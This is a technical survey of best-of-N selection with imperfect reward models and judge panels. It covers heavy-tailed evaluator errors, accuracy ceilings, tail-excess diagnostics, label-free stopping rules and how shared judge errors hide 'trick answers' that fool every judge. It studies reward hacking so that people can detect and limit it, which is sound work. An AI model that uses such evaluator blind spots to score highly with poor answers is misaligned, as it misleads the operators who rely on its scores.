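With normal (Gaussian) errors, a wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs only 9. An error of 9 is more than ten thousand times as likely as an error of 10, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. This ratio grows with the score, so more search always helps.

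Laplace errors have somewhat heavier tails, so large errors are less rare. An error one unit smaller is about 2.7 times as likely, however high the score. So beyond a certain point, a higher score adds no information, and the accuracy-versus-N curve levels off at 73%.

The Student-t distribution has much heavier tails. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about the answer. Q falls back to the average of all answers, here 50%. If any N gives better results than a random pick, the curve must therefore peak and then decline.

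The last case is the most harmful, even though all its errors are normally distributed. Wrong answers have more variable scores, so they get nearly all the highest scores, and a wide enough search almost always returns a wrong answer. An evaluator might behave like this if it scores correct answers consistently but wrong ones erratically.

The distinction between light and heavy tails comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some trained models get arbitrarily high proxy scores while being no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is evidence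 against heavy tails, but it doesn't rule out light-tailed errors that are larger on bad answers.

Gui and colleagues simulated these cases with searches of up to 512 candidates. In their main set of simulations, quality never declined with normal errors, but it always did with Student-t errors that had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

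Making the evaluator more accurate delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. When errors were larger on worse answers, quality declined within 512 candidates in four of six simulations, including one where the evaluator ordered random pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

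Even rare heavy-tailed errors can cause a decline. If an evaluator's errors are usually normally distributed but occasionally heavy-tailed, the heavy-tailed ones account for nearly all the extreme scores once N is large enough. Making them rarer only increases the N at which quality starts to fall.

### Why curves level off

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the evaluator's ROC curve to derive an exact formula for the level at which accuracy settles when answers are either right or wrong. This curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. Lowering the threshold traces the curve from the origin to the top-right corner.

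Let π be the model's accuracy on a question when it answers once, and let a be the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. The slope is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive a score near the very top. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

aπ / (aπ + 1 − π).

With π = 30% and a = 10, accuracy levels off at 81%. With a = 1, top scores carry no information and accuracy returns to 30%. Accuracy approaches 100% if some correct answers outscore every wrong one.

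The ROC curve also shows whether accuracy can fall. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't if the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that Q never falls as the score rises, because the slope at a given score measures how strongly that score favours a correct answer.

Rejection sampling has the same ceiling as best-of-N. It draws answers one at a time until one scores above a threshold, and its accuracy approaches the ceiling as the threshold rises. It usually needs fewer draws on average than best-of-N to reach a given accuracy, but the evaluator's mistakes near the top of its ranking still limit the result.

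This explains the ceiling that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found for imperfect unit tests. Suppose every correct program passes the tests and so do 5% of wrong ones. Best-of-N has to pick at random among the programs that pass, so more samples stop helping once at least one program is almost certain to pass. The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Programs that are correct | Accuracy at N = 1 | Accuracy at N = 10 | Ceiling |
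|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 88% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 17% |

The tests are equally good in both rows, with a slope of 1/0.05 = 20, but wrong programs are so common on the hard task that most passing programs are wrong. Better tests would raise both ceilings, but increasing N can't. A flat average can also hide opposite trends, with accuracy rising on some prompts and falling on others.

Results at small N don't reveal where the ceiling is. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by

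π(1 − π)(2A − 1),

where A is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. A depends on the whole ROC curve, but the ceiling depends only on its slope at the origin. Two evaluators can therefore perform identically at N = 2 and have very different ceilings.

Dorner and colleagues observed this with language models that graded maths answers from 0 to 10. For selected questions, they scored 1,000 answers per question and used the ROC curves to predict accuracy at larger N, and the predictions were close. On one question, several graders gave almost the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over a full test set of grade-school problems, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small N but clearly differed as N grew.

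They also prove that results from a short search can't determine how accurate an evaluator will be in a longer one. For any evaluator whose accuracy settles below 100%, and any N up to which it is tested, two other evaluators would give almost identical results over the tested range, but the accuracy of one later approaches 0% and that of the other approaches 100%. Knowing that the ROC curve is concave would rule out the fall, but accuracy could still end up anywhere from its current level to nearly 100%.

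### When best-of-N is a sound choice

With an exploitable evaluator, best-of-N can be pushed too far, so one might ask whether another selection rule would do better. Two theoretical papers give different answers, partly because they define success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure average true quality. They compare the selected answers with those of some better system and ask how far behind best-of-N can be in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, their bound on the gap is

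C/N + ε√N.

Here ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the model's own answers, and C measures how far the better system's answers are from what the model usually writes. If the model rarely produces answers like the better system's, C is large and finding one takes more samples.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a wider search is more likely to find a good answer. The second term grows because the evaluator's errors may not be evenly spread. An average squared error of ε² could come entirely from one answer in N, with the evaluator wrong by ε√N on that answer and exactly right on the rest. With N = 100, an evaluator with a root-mean-square error of ε = 0.01 could be wrong by 0.1 on the answers the search selects.

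If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms both equal 0.1 at N = 100. The best possible method could achieve a gap of about √(Cε²), or 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N can't match the best method at any N. Best-of-N comes close if no answer is many times more likely under the better system than under the model.

InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, computes a score cutoff and samples from the answers above it, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff, rather than always choosing the top answer. More candidates make this procedure more precise without pushing the choice towards more extreme scores, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In a test on grade-school maths, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's didn't fall.

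*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. It measures success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a random answer from the same model, and the evaluator's error by the share of random pairs of answers that the evaluator puts in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor.

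The results differ because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another, so a brilliant answer counts the same as one that is slightly better than usual. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare answers of unusually high quality, and missing these barely changes the win rate. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose users compare pairs of answers, but average quality is more appropriate when a single very bad answer could do serious damage. For right-or-wrong tasks the two measures are equivalent, and the papers agree that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

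They also agree that N can be too large. The bound from Sriraman and Block includes a term of about N times the share of misordered pairs. If the evaluator misorders 1% of pairs, this term is 10% at N = 10 and 100% at N = 100, where the bound guarantees nothing. Like the earlier bound, this one describes the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated at the top, and measuring Q shows whether they are.

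As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. Once N is well above M, further candidates hardly change the result, but the choice of M still matters. In the invented example with two turning points, picking from the top fifth gives an average quality of 0.63, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N up to 1,000. Picking from the top twentieth gives only 0.11.

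### Measuring the top of the ranking

The same averages give a direct measure of exploitation risk. Tail excess is the average true quality of the top-ranked candidates minus the average of all candidates. For the part of the ranking above quantile τ, it is

1/(1 − τ) × ∫ (Q(u) − V(1)) du, with u running from τ to 1.

If tail excess is negative, the answers the evaluator scores highest are worse than random ones. In the invented example, tail excess is +0.10 for the top fifth but −0.42 for the top twentieth, so the width of the tail should match the planned search, for example the top 1/N. A positive value doesn't show that N is below its best value, because quality can fall well below its peak and still be better than that of a random pick.

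Gui and colleagues measured tail excess in the 65 pairings of a task with a reward model that the first section described. The data came from a public benchmark with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models. The tasks covered maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Tail excess compared the top four answers with all 32. It was negative in six pairings, all on the programming task. The table gives tail excess and losses in percentage points of correctness:

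| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance, given how many pairings the researchers tested.

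All six models ordered pairs of programs about as well as chance, or worse, so an ordinary accuracy check would have raised concern about them without a separate check of the top of the ranking.

To test whether tail excess could guide the choice of N, the researchers split the prompts for each pairing in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they capped N at the value that worked best there and measured the cap's effect on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The cap clearly improved correctness in nine of the 130 resulting tests, eight on programming and one on science.

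Tail excess predicted these nine cases with an AUC of 0.983, so a randomly chosen case where the cap clearly helped had a lower tail excess than a randomly chosen other case 98.3% of the time. The share of correctly ordered pairs had an AUC of 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference between the two AUCs, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero, so the data don't show that tail excess is the better predictor. Unlike the share of correctly ordered pairs, though, tail excess also indicates which values of N are risky. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without labels, had an AUC of only 0.355.

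In the six pairings with negative tail excess, capping N raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. Over all 65 pairings the average gain was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. A version of soft best-of-N that used ranks instead of scores did about as well, with average gains of 9.2 points in the six pairings and 0.68 points over all 65.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models with negative tail excess also had positive values for some of the four language models. An operator who replaces the model that writes the answers therefore needs new labels, even if the evaluator stays the same.

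The highest-ranked wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include documentation. They were less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output. This suggests that the reward models gave higher scores to programs that looked polished, but the comparison can't show that these features caused the high scores.

The cause was also hard to identify in the maths experiment, where the reward model Tulu-3 8B did much worse when it saw answers without their questions. Tail excess for the top 1% fell from +5.4 to −3.1 points, which fits the decline in the accuracy-versus-N curve. The failing version also put the answer in place of the user's message, and this unusual format, rather than the missing questions, may have caused much of the problem. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced each question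 with "[Question omitted]", tail excess recovered to about +5 points and the clear decline disappeared.

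## Warning signs in the scores alone

Tail excess and the accuracy-versus-N curve both need reference labels, which take money and time to collect. Proxy scores require almost no extra computation, because a best-of-N system already computes one for every candidate. Several recent methods are therefore designed to detect or limit exploitation without labels. Each depends on an assumption about which answers get the high scores, and that assumption can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

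### Why the winning score always rises

Let F(s) be the fraction of a model's answers to one prompt that score s or less. The winner of N candidates scores s or less only if all N do, which has probability F(s)^N. So F alone determines the distribution of winning scores at every N. For example, if single answers have standard normal scores, the median winning score is 1.50 at N = 10, 2.46 at N = 100 and 3.20 at N = 1,000.

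An operator who has logged 1,000 scores for a prompt can calculate this curve up to N = 1,000 without running any searches. Running them would add no information about true quality, because F already predicts the winning scores. Those scores would rise the same way if the evaluator assigned the same set of scores at random. Neither the rise nor its speed is evidence, on its own, of good selection or of exploitation.

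### Identical scores, opposite results

F doesn't show which answers are correct. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and among the top-scoring tenth the share is 90%. Now imagine a second evaluator that gives exactly the same set of scores, but with every label swapped, so that each correct answer becomes wrong and each wrong one correct. Best-of-N then has these accuracies:

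| N | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50% | 54% | 75% | 90% |
| Swapped labels | 50% | 46% | 25% | 10% |

Every statistic that uses only the scores is the same in both rows, including the average, the spread, the shape of the upper tail and the gap between first and second place. So none of them can distinguish the good evaluator from the bad one, however many candidates the operator draws, even if the operator knows that half the answers are correct.

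Gui and colleagues prove the general version for right-or-wrong answers. The chance that an answer with a given score is correct depends on the model's overall accuracy and on how often correct answers get that score relative to wrong ones. F mixes correct and wrong answers, so its shape doesn't determine this ratio.

### What an assumption can add

An assumption helps if it rules out one of the two rows. Suppose the score is true quality plus an error whose distribution is the same for good and bad answers. If quality has an upper limit, extreme scores must come from extreme errors, so the top of F shows how heavy the tail of the errors is. When N rises from 100 to 10,000, the largest error grows about 1.5-fold for normal errors, twofold for Laplace errors and 4.6-fold for Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom.

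In this model, a winning score that keeps climbing steeply as the search widens is a warning sign, because errors with tails as heavy as Student-t eventually bring accuracy back to that of a random pick (see the previous section). But if the errors differ between correct and wrong answers, the steep climb could come from correct answers alone, in which case a wider search helps.

Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the scores of low-quality answers separately to see how heavy-tailed the errors are. This again requires labels, but only enough to identify a set of wrong answers.

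### Competition between two tails

A more detailed assumption leads to a rule for when to stop sampling. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), best-of-N succeeds if the top correct answer scores higher than the top wrong one.

Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies near μ + σ√(2 log m). With few candidates the means matter most. As N grows, the square root grows too, and the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins whatever its mean. This gives four possible curves:

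| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

For other distributions, the start of the curve depends on whether a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one, and the end depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. If the tails are closely matched, accuracy levels off at an intermediate value. So a heavy tail in the overall scores is harmless if it consists of correct answers.

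In the second row of the table, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when μc + σc√(2 log N) equals μw + σw√(2 log N). Solving for N gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Yano and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule that needs no labels:

1. Score the candidates as the model writes them.
2. Fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far.
3. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
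4. If the lower one has the larger spread, calculate n*, and stop once the number of candidates has reached it. Otherwise, continue to the planned N.
5. Return the highest-scoring candidate found.

The rule never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation behind n* is poor for smaller sets.

### How fragile n* is

The formula for n* divides by the square of the small gap between the spreads and then takes an exponential, so small errors in the spreads change n* greatly. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 23 for a spread gap of 0.4, about 259 for a gap of 0.3 and about 270,000 for a gap of 0.2.

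Such precision is hard to get. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, and the operator has 1,000 candidates, half of them correct, with every label known. The estimated spread gap still has a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to move n* anywhere from about 11 to about 66. With 32 candidates, the standard error is about 0.3, nearly as large as the gap itself. The stopping rule works without the labels, so its estimates are even less certain.

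Even with exact inputs, n* is not the best N, because accuracy has usually been falling for a while by the time N reaches n*. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the wrong answers catch up. The next table assumes that half the answers are correct, the means differ by 1, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Spread gap | n* | Best N | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at n* |
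|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23 | about 8 | 67% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 259 | about 15 | 71% | 64% |

The best N only doubles between the two rows, while n* grows elevenfold. n* agreed well with the best N in Yano and colleagues' simulations, but the table shows that it doesn't always. A more exact version of the formula, which also uses the share of correct answers, made very little difference to accuracy in their tests.

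### Tests on pools of 10,000 answers

The tests used an existing dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. It has 2,878 pairings of a problem with the language model that answered it. Six reward models scored the answers, and Yano and colleagues drew sets of up to 8,192 answers from each pool.

The main result is for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with which accuracy fell especially often as search increased. The stopping rule beat ordinary best-of-N with far fewer samples where accuracy fell, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. This reward model is useful for demonstrating the rule, but it makes the problem look more frequent than it was with the other reward models.

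They also report exact figures for four of the other reward models. The "harmed" columns cover only cases where wider search reduced accuracy, and all other columns are for a planned N of 8,192.

| Reward model | All cases, full search | All cases, with stopping | Harmed, N = 32 | Harmed, full search | Harmed, with stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
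| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Across all cases, stopping early changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and saved between a fifth and a third of the samples. In the harmed cases, it prevented only about 30% to 45% of the loss beyond N = 32. So the rule is a reasonable way to save computing time but a weak safeguard.

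Yano and colleagues could identify the harmed cases only with labels, and choosing cases this way can exaggerate how far accuracy would fall with fresh candidates. At N = 8,192, the single top-scoring answer in a pool of 10,000 is selected more than half the time, so a case can count as harmed largely because that one answer happened to be wrong.

### When the fit names the wrong group

Step 3 of the rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which rules out swapped labels. Yano and colleagues checked this assumption against the real labels, and it held in 88.9% of cases.

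In 1.4% of cases, wrong answers had a higher average score and correct answers had a wider spread. The rule could then stop at the bottom of a dip and miss the later recovery. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least 1.0 reduces these cases to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases in which stopping could help from 70.8% to 57.2%.

In the remaining cases, just under 10%, wrong answers had both a higher average score and a spread at least as wide as that of correct answers. With normally distributed scores, accuracy then falls from the first extra candidate. The rule labels the wrong answers as correct, and because that group has the wider spread, it keeps sampling and gives no warning in the cases where searching is most harmful.

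The normal distribution fits the scores only roughly. When Skywork Qwen3-1.7B scored answers to competition problems from the model Pythia-12B, the normal distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong answers. A skewed version passed more often, at 65% and 43%. Since n* depends on the far upper tail, a distribution that fits most scores well can still give a wrong estimate of n*.

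Although 70.8% of cases meet the condition for eventual decline, overall accuracy in the table above was as high at N = 8,192 as at any smaller N. This is partly because the decline can start at an N too large to reach in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 on the Pythia problems, the average score variance was 2.5 for wrong answers and 2.3 for correct ones, with means 1.5 apart. These averages give an n* above 10^100.

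### Best-of-Tails

A system can keep all its candidates and select among them less aggressively, instead of stopping early. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the shape of the top scores to adjust how aggressively it selects for each prompt.

They rescale scores so that the maximum possible is 1, then assume that the fraction of answers within a distance d of this maximum is about d^(1/κ), where κ measures how heavy the tail is. With κ = 2, 10% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum. With κ = 0.5, only one in 10,000 does. A "heavy tail" here means that many answers score close to the maximum, whereas in the previous section it meant that a few answers have extreme scores.

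The method estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tails of distributions. For example, suppose the five highest scores among 16 answers are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.68. The top four are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 below the maximum possible score of 1, and the fifth is 0.32 below it. Dividing the fifth distance by each of the other four gives ratios of 16, 8, 4 and 2. The estimate is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, κ = 1.73.

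When κ is small, Best-of-Tails behaves like soft best-of-N, which strongly favours high scores. When κ is large, it moves towards InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious rule from Huang and colleagues. With soft best-of-N weights of e^(10 × score), an answer scoring 1.0 is about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5. With the matching cautious weights, 1 + 10 × score, it is only 1.8 times as likely, and with the halfway setting, 2.9 times.

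The reason is a trade-off between gain and risk. If high scores are very rare, a cautious rule will seldom pick one, so it wastes most of the search. If many answers score near the maximum, Hsu and colleagues argue that strong selection gains little more and gives the evaluator's errors more influence. Their proof bounds the average size of those errors but doesn't show whether the answers near the top are correct. The method would therefore make the same choices if the correct and incorrect labels were swapped.

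Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on school maths, multiple-choice science and competition maths, with three language models, four reward models and searches of up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without declining later. It showed the same pattern on open-ended requests, although there another reward model's scores stood in for true quality.

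These results support hedging, but they don't show that κ detects exploitation. A fairer test would compare the estimated κ with a fixed halfway setting, or with κ values shuffled between prompts. If those worked as well, the benefit would come from the milder weights, not from the tail estimate.

The estimate also depends on knowing the maximum score, and many reward models have no maximum. If the maximum in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, the same 16 answers would give κ = 0.36 instead of 1.73, and the method would select much more aggressively. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates and can be misleading when the scores form several separate clusters. The stopping rule from Yano and colleagues needs two such clusters, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers.

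### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The text of an answer contains more information than its score. A reward model is likely to be least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so a system can penalise unfamiliar answers without checking whether they are correct. Yu, Wu and Block do this with a second, smaller network in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

The small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its layers computes from an answer. It trains only on typical answers from the language model, so it predicts well on similar ones and badly on unusual ones. The system then selects the answer with the highest value of

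proxy score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards prediction error so that a system explores new situations.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network on answers to grade-school maths problems and tested it on new ones (GSM8K), on harder competition problems (MATH-500) and on non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

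| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on grade-school maths. On the other two tests, the penalty alone did better than the combination, so the system would have done best to ignore the reward model and return the most typical answer. In those cases the penalty worked mainly as a replacement for a bad evaluator. An operator without labels wouldn't know that the evaluator needed replacing, or which λ to use.

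The penalty seems to work better when the small network predicts the reward model's own features. With those features, accuracy at N = 512 on grade-school maths reached 81.0%, compared with at most 74.9% at any penalty strength when the small network predicted the features of a random network. Making the small network larger improved its predictions, but the larger versions did no better at selection and often slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

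Some of the gain may come from penalising badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also failed to give its result in the format the prompt requested, which made it unlike the typical answers. Such a penalty can catch malformed answers without detecting errors in their reasoning. It would miss a mistake that the language model makes often, because the mistake looks familiar, and it would mark down a correct solution that takes an unusual route.

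### How far the studies conflict

When Gui and colleagues tested caps on N, the spread of the top scores predicted poorly where a cap would help, with an AUC of 0.355 (chance is 0.5).

An AUC below 0.5 means the spread tended to be smaller where a cap helped. The 95% interval runs from 0.133 to 0.589 and includes chance, so an operator can't rely on reversing the signal. The difference from tail excess is much clearer, with an interval of 0.384 to 0.858.

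This looks like a contradiction of the two methods that rely on score tails, but the studies measured different things:

- **The statistic.** The spread of the top scores is neither κ nor n*. Gui and colleagues couldn't test Best-of-Tails on their data, because the reward models' scores had no known maximum.
- **The search breadth.** Their pools had 32 answers per prompt. Hsu and colleagues consider their estimate noisy below 50, and the stopping rule never acts before 32.
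- **The question.** Gui and colleagues asked which pairings of a task and a reward model were at risk. The other two studies adjusted the selection for each prompt and measured the average result.

Gui and colleagues derive the same condition for normally distributed scores as Yano and colleagues. As the search broadens, the selected answer eventually comes from the group, correct or wrong, whose scores have the wider spread. Both analyses attribute this to the difference between correct and wrong answers.

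The disagreement is about how safely an operator can assume that correct answers score higher. This was true in 88.9% of the cases Yano and colleagues examined. In the data from Gui and colleagues, the serious failures came from programming tasks on which four of the six failing reward models ranked a wrong program above a correct one more than half the time. Under the stopping rule's assumptions, the rule picks the wrong group in those cases. The assumption can therefore hold for most prompts and still fail on the ones that need a warning.

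### When a change in scores is informative

The F^N argument holds while the prompts, the generator and the evaluator stay the same. If winning scores no longer match what F predicts, at least one of these has changed, or the candidates are no longer independent draws.

At N = 100, for example, the winner should score in the top 0.1% of single answers for about 10% of prompts. If this share rises to 30%, the old F no longer describes the system. Rerunning a fixed set of old prompts helps find the cause. If their scores have changed too, the generator or the evaluator is different. Otherwise, the new prompts probably explain the shift.

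Winning scores are especially sensitive to changes that affect few candidates. Suppose the trick answers from the first section began to appear after a model update, at a rate of one candidate in a thousand. They would barely alter a sample of single scores, but at N = 100 they would make up about 10% of winners.

A better generator or easier prompts can raise scores just as much as trick answers can, so the shift is a reason to collect new labels but doesn't establish that the evaluator is being exploited. Scores that match the prediction don't rule out exploitation either, because any trick answers already present when the operator first recorded F are part of the baseline.

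## What disagreement among judges shows and hides

One evaluator's scores can't show whether the answers it scores highest are good. A second judge might catch errors the first one missed, but only if the two make different mistakes. If a wrong program looks polished enough to get a high score from every judge, five judges will all give the same wrong verdict.

Extra judges can help in two ways. A panel of judges can select the answer by average score, and the spread of their scores shows how much they disagree about it. Alternatively, a judge held out of the selection can score the chosen answers afterwards, which shows whether it rates them as highly as the selecting judge did.

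### Two checks, step by step

To measure disagreement within a panel:

1. Have every judge score every candidate.
2. Put the judges on a common scale, using answers set aside for this, and subtract each judge's average score for the prompt. Otherwise a judge that is merely stricter than the rest would seem to disagree.
3. Select the candidate with the highest average score.
4. Measure disagreement about that candidate as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel average.
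5. Repeat for several values of N and average over prompts.

To measure the gap to a held-out judge:

1. Choose a judge that has no role in selecting answers or in training the evaluator.
2. Put its scores and the selecting judge's on a common scale, so that the gap is zero at N = 1.
3. Have it score a stored pool of candidates, then apply the formula for V(N) with its scores in place of the reference labels.
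4. Do the same with the selecting judge's own scores, and plot the two curves together.

| Pattern as N grows | Likely meaning | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rises | Winners impress some judges but not others | Some judges recognise unusually good answers |
| Disagreement is flat or falls | The judges agree that the winners are good | The judges share an error |
| Held-out score rises, but more slowly than the selecting judge's | Ordinary score inflation | The held-out judge shares part of a harmful error |
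| Held-out score falls | Exploitation | The held-out judge underrates good answers |
| Both scores rise together | Real improvement | Both judges make the same error |

A widening gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation because noise alone can widen it, as in the first section's model without trick answers. Correlated errors can also shrink the gap. At N = 100 in that model, the gap would be 1.77 if the judges' errors were independent, but only 0.89 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, because the held-out judge would repeat half of the winner's error. A fall in the held-out score is a more direct sign of harm.

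### Why the spread misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that judges share from those they don't. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + u(j),

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u(j) is that judge's own error. The panel average is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the judges' own errors. Subtracting it from judge j's score leaves u(j) − ū. The shared error cancels out of the spread, just as true quality does, but all of it remains in the average that picks the winner.

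Suppose there are J judges, each with error variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. Then

- average disagreement = σ² (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ)
- error variance of the panel average = σ² (1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ)

For five judges with an error variance of 1:

| Error correlation | Disagreement | Error variance of the panel average | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
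| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Judges whose errors are more correlated disagree less, even though a panel of them is riskier to rely on. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. It equals J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.6, it can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many judges are added.

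In every row, disagreement and the panel's error variance add up to 1, which is the error variance of a single judge. An operator who knew this single-judge variance could work out the risk from the disagreement, but measuring it requires reference labels. Without them, a disagreement of 0.32 could also come from five independent judges with an error variance of 0.4 each, whose average would have an error variance of only 0.08.

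### Trick answers that fool some judges or all of them

The spread of scores does reveal errors that only some of the judges make. Suppose five judges score the first section's trick answer, which is one candidate in a thousand and has a true quality of −2. Each judge gives it either 10 or the correct score of −2. On ordinary answers, the judges' errors are independent with variance 1.

| Judges giving it 10 | Panel average for the trick answer | Disagreement about it | Winners' true quality at N = 1,000 | Winners' disagreement at N = 1,000 |
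|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 23 | 2.96 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 35 | −0.18 | 22 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.3 |

When one judge is mistaken, the trick answer's average score is too low for it to win, so the panel prevents the harm. When three are mistaken, the trick answer wins whenever it is present, but the judges' disagreement about the winning answers rises from 0.8 to 22, which is a clear warning. When five are mistaken, the harm is the same but disagreement falls, and an operator could easily read the fall as growing confidence.

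When the judges' errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, disagreement about the winner doesn't change with N. The panel's average error is then independent of the judges' distances from the average, so selecting for a high average doesn't change those distances. Score inflation can therefore keep growing with N without any increase in disagreement.

### How fast the overstatement can grow

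Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a panel can overstate the winner's quality. If the tails of the panel's average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, and its average error for the prompt is zero, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log N).

Their proof uses the fact that the largest of N errors averages at most (log N)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ. Choosing the λ that minimizes this expression gives the bound. On average, the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

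At N = 100, the bound is 1.36 for the five independent judges and 2.50 for the judges with correlation 0.6. If true quality and the errors were both normally distributed and quality had a variance of 1, the actual averages would be about 0.46 and 1.32, so the bound is loose. It still shows why shared error matters more in a wide search.

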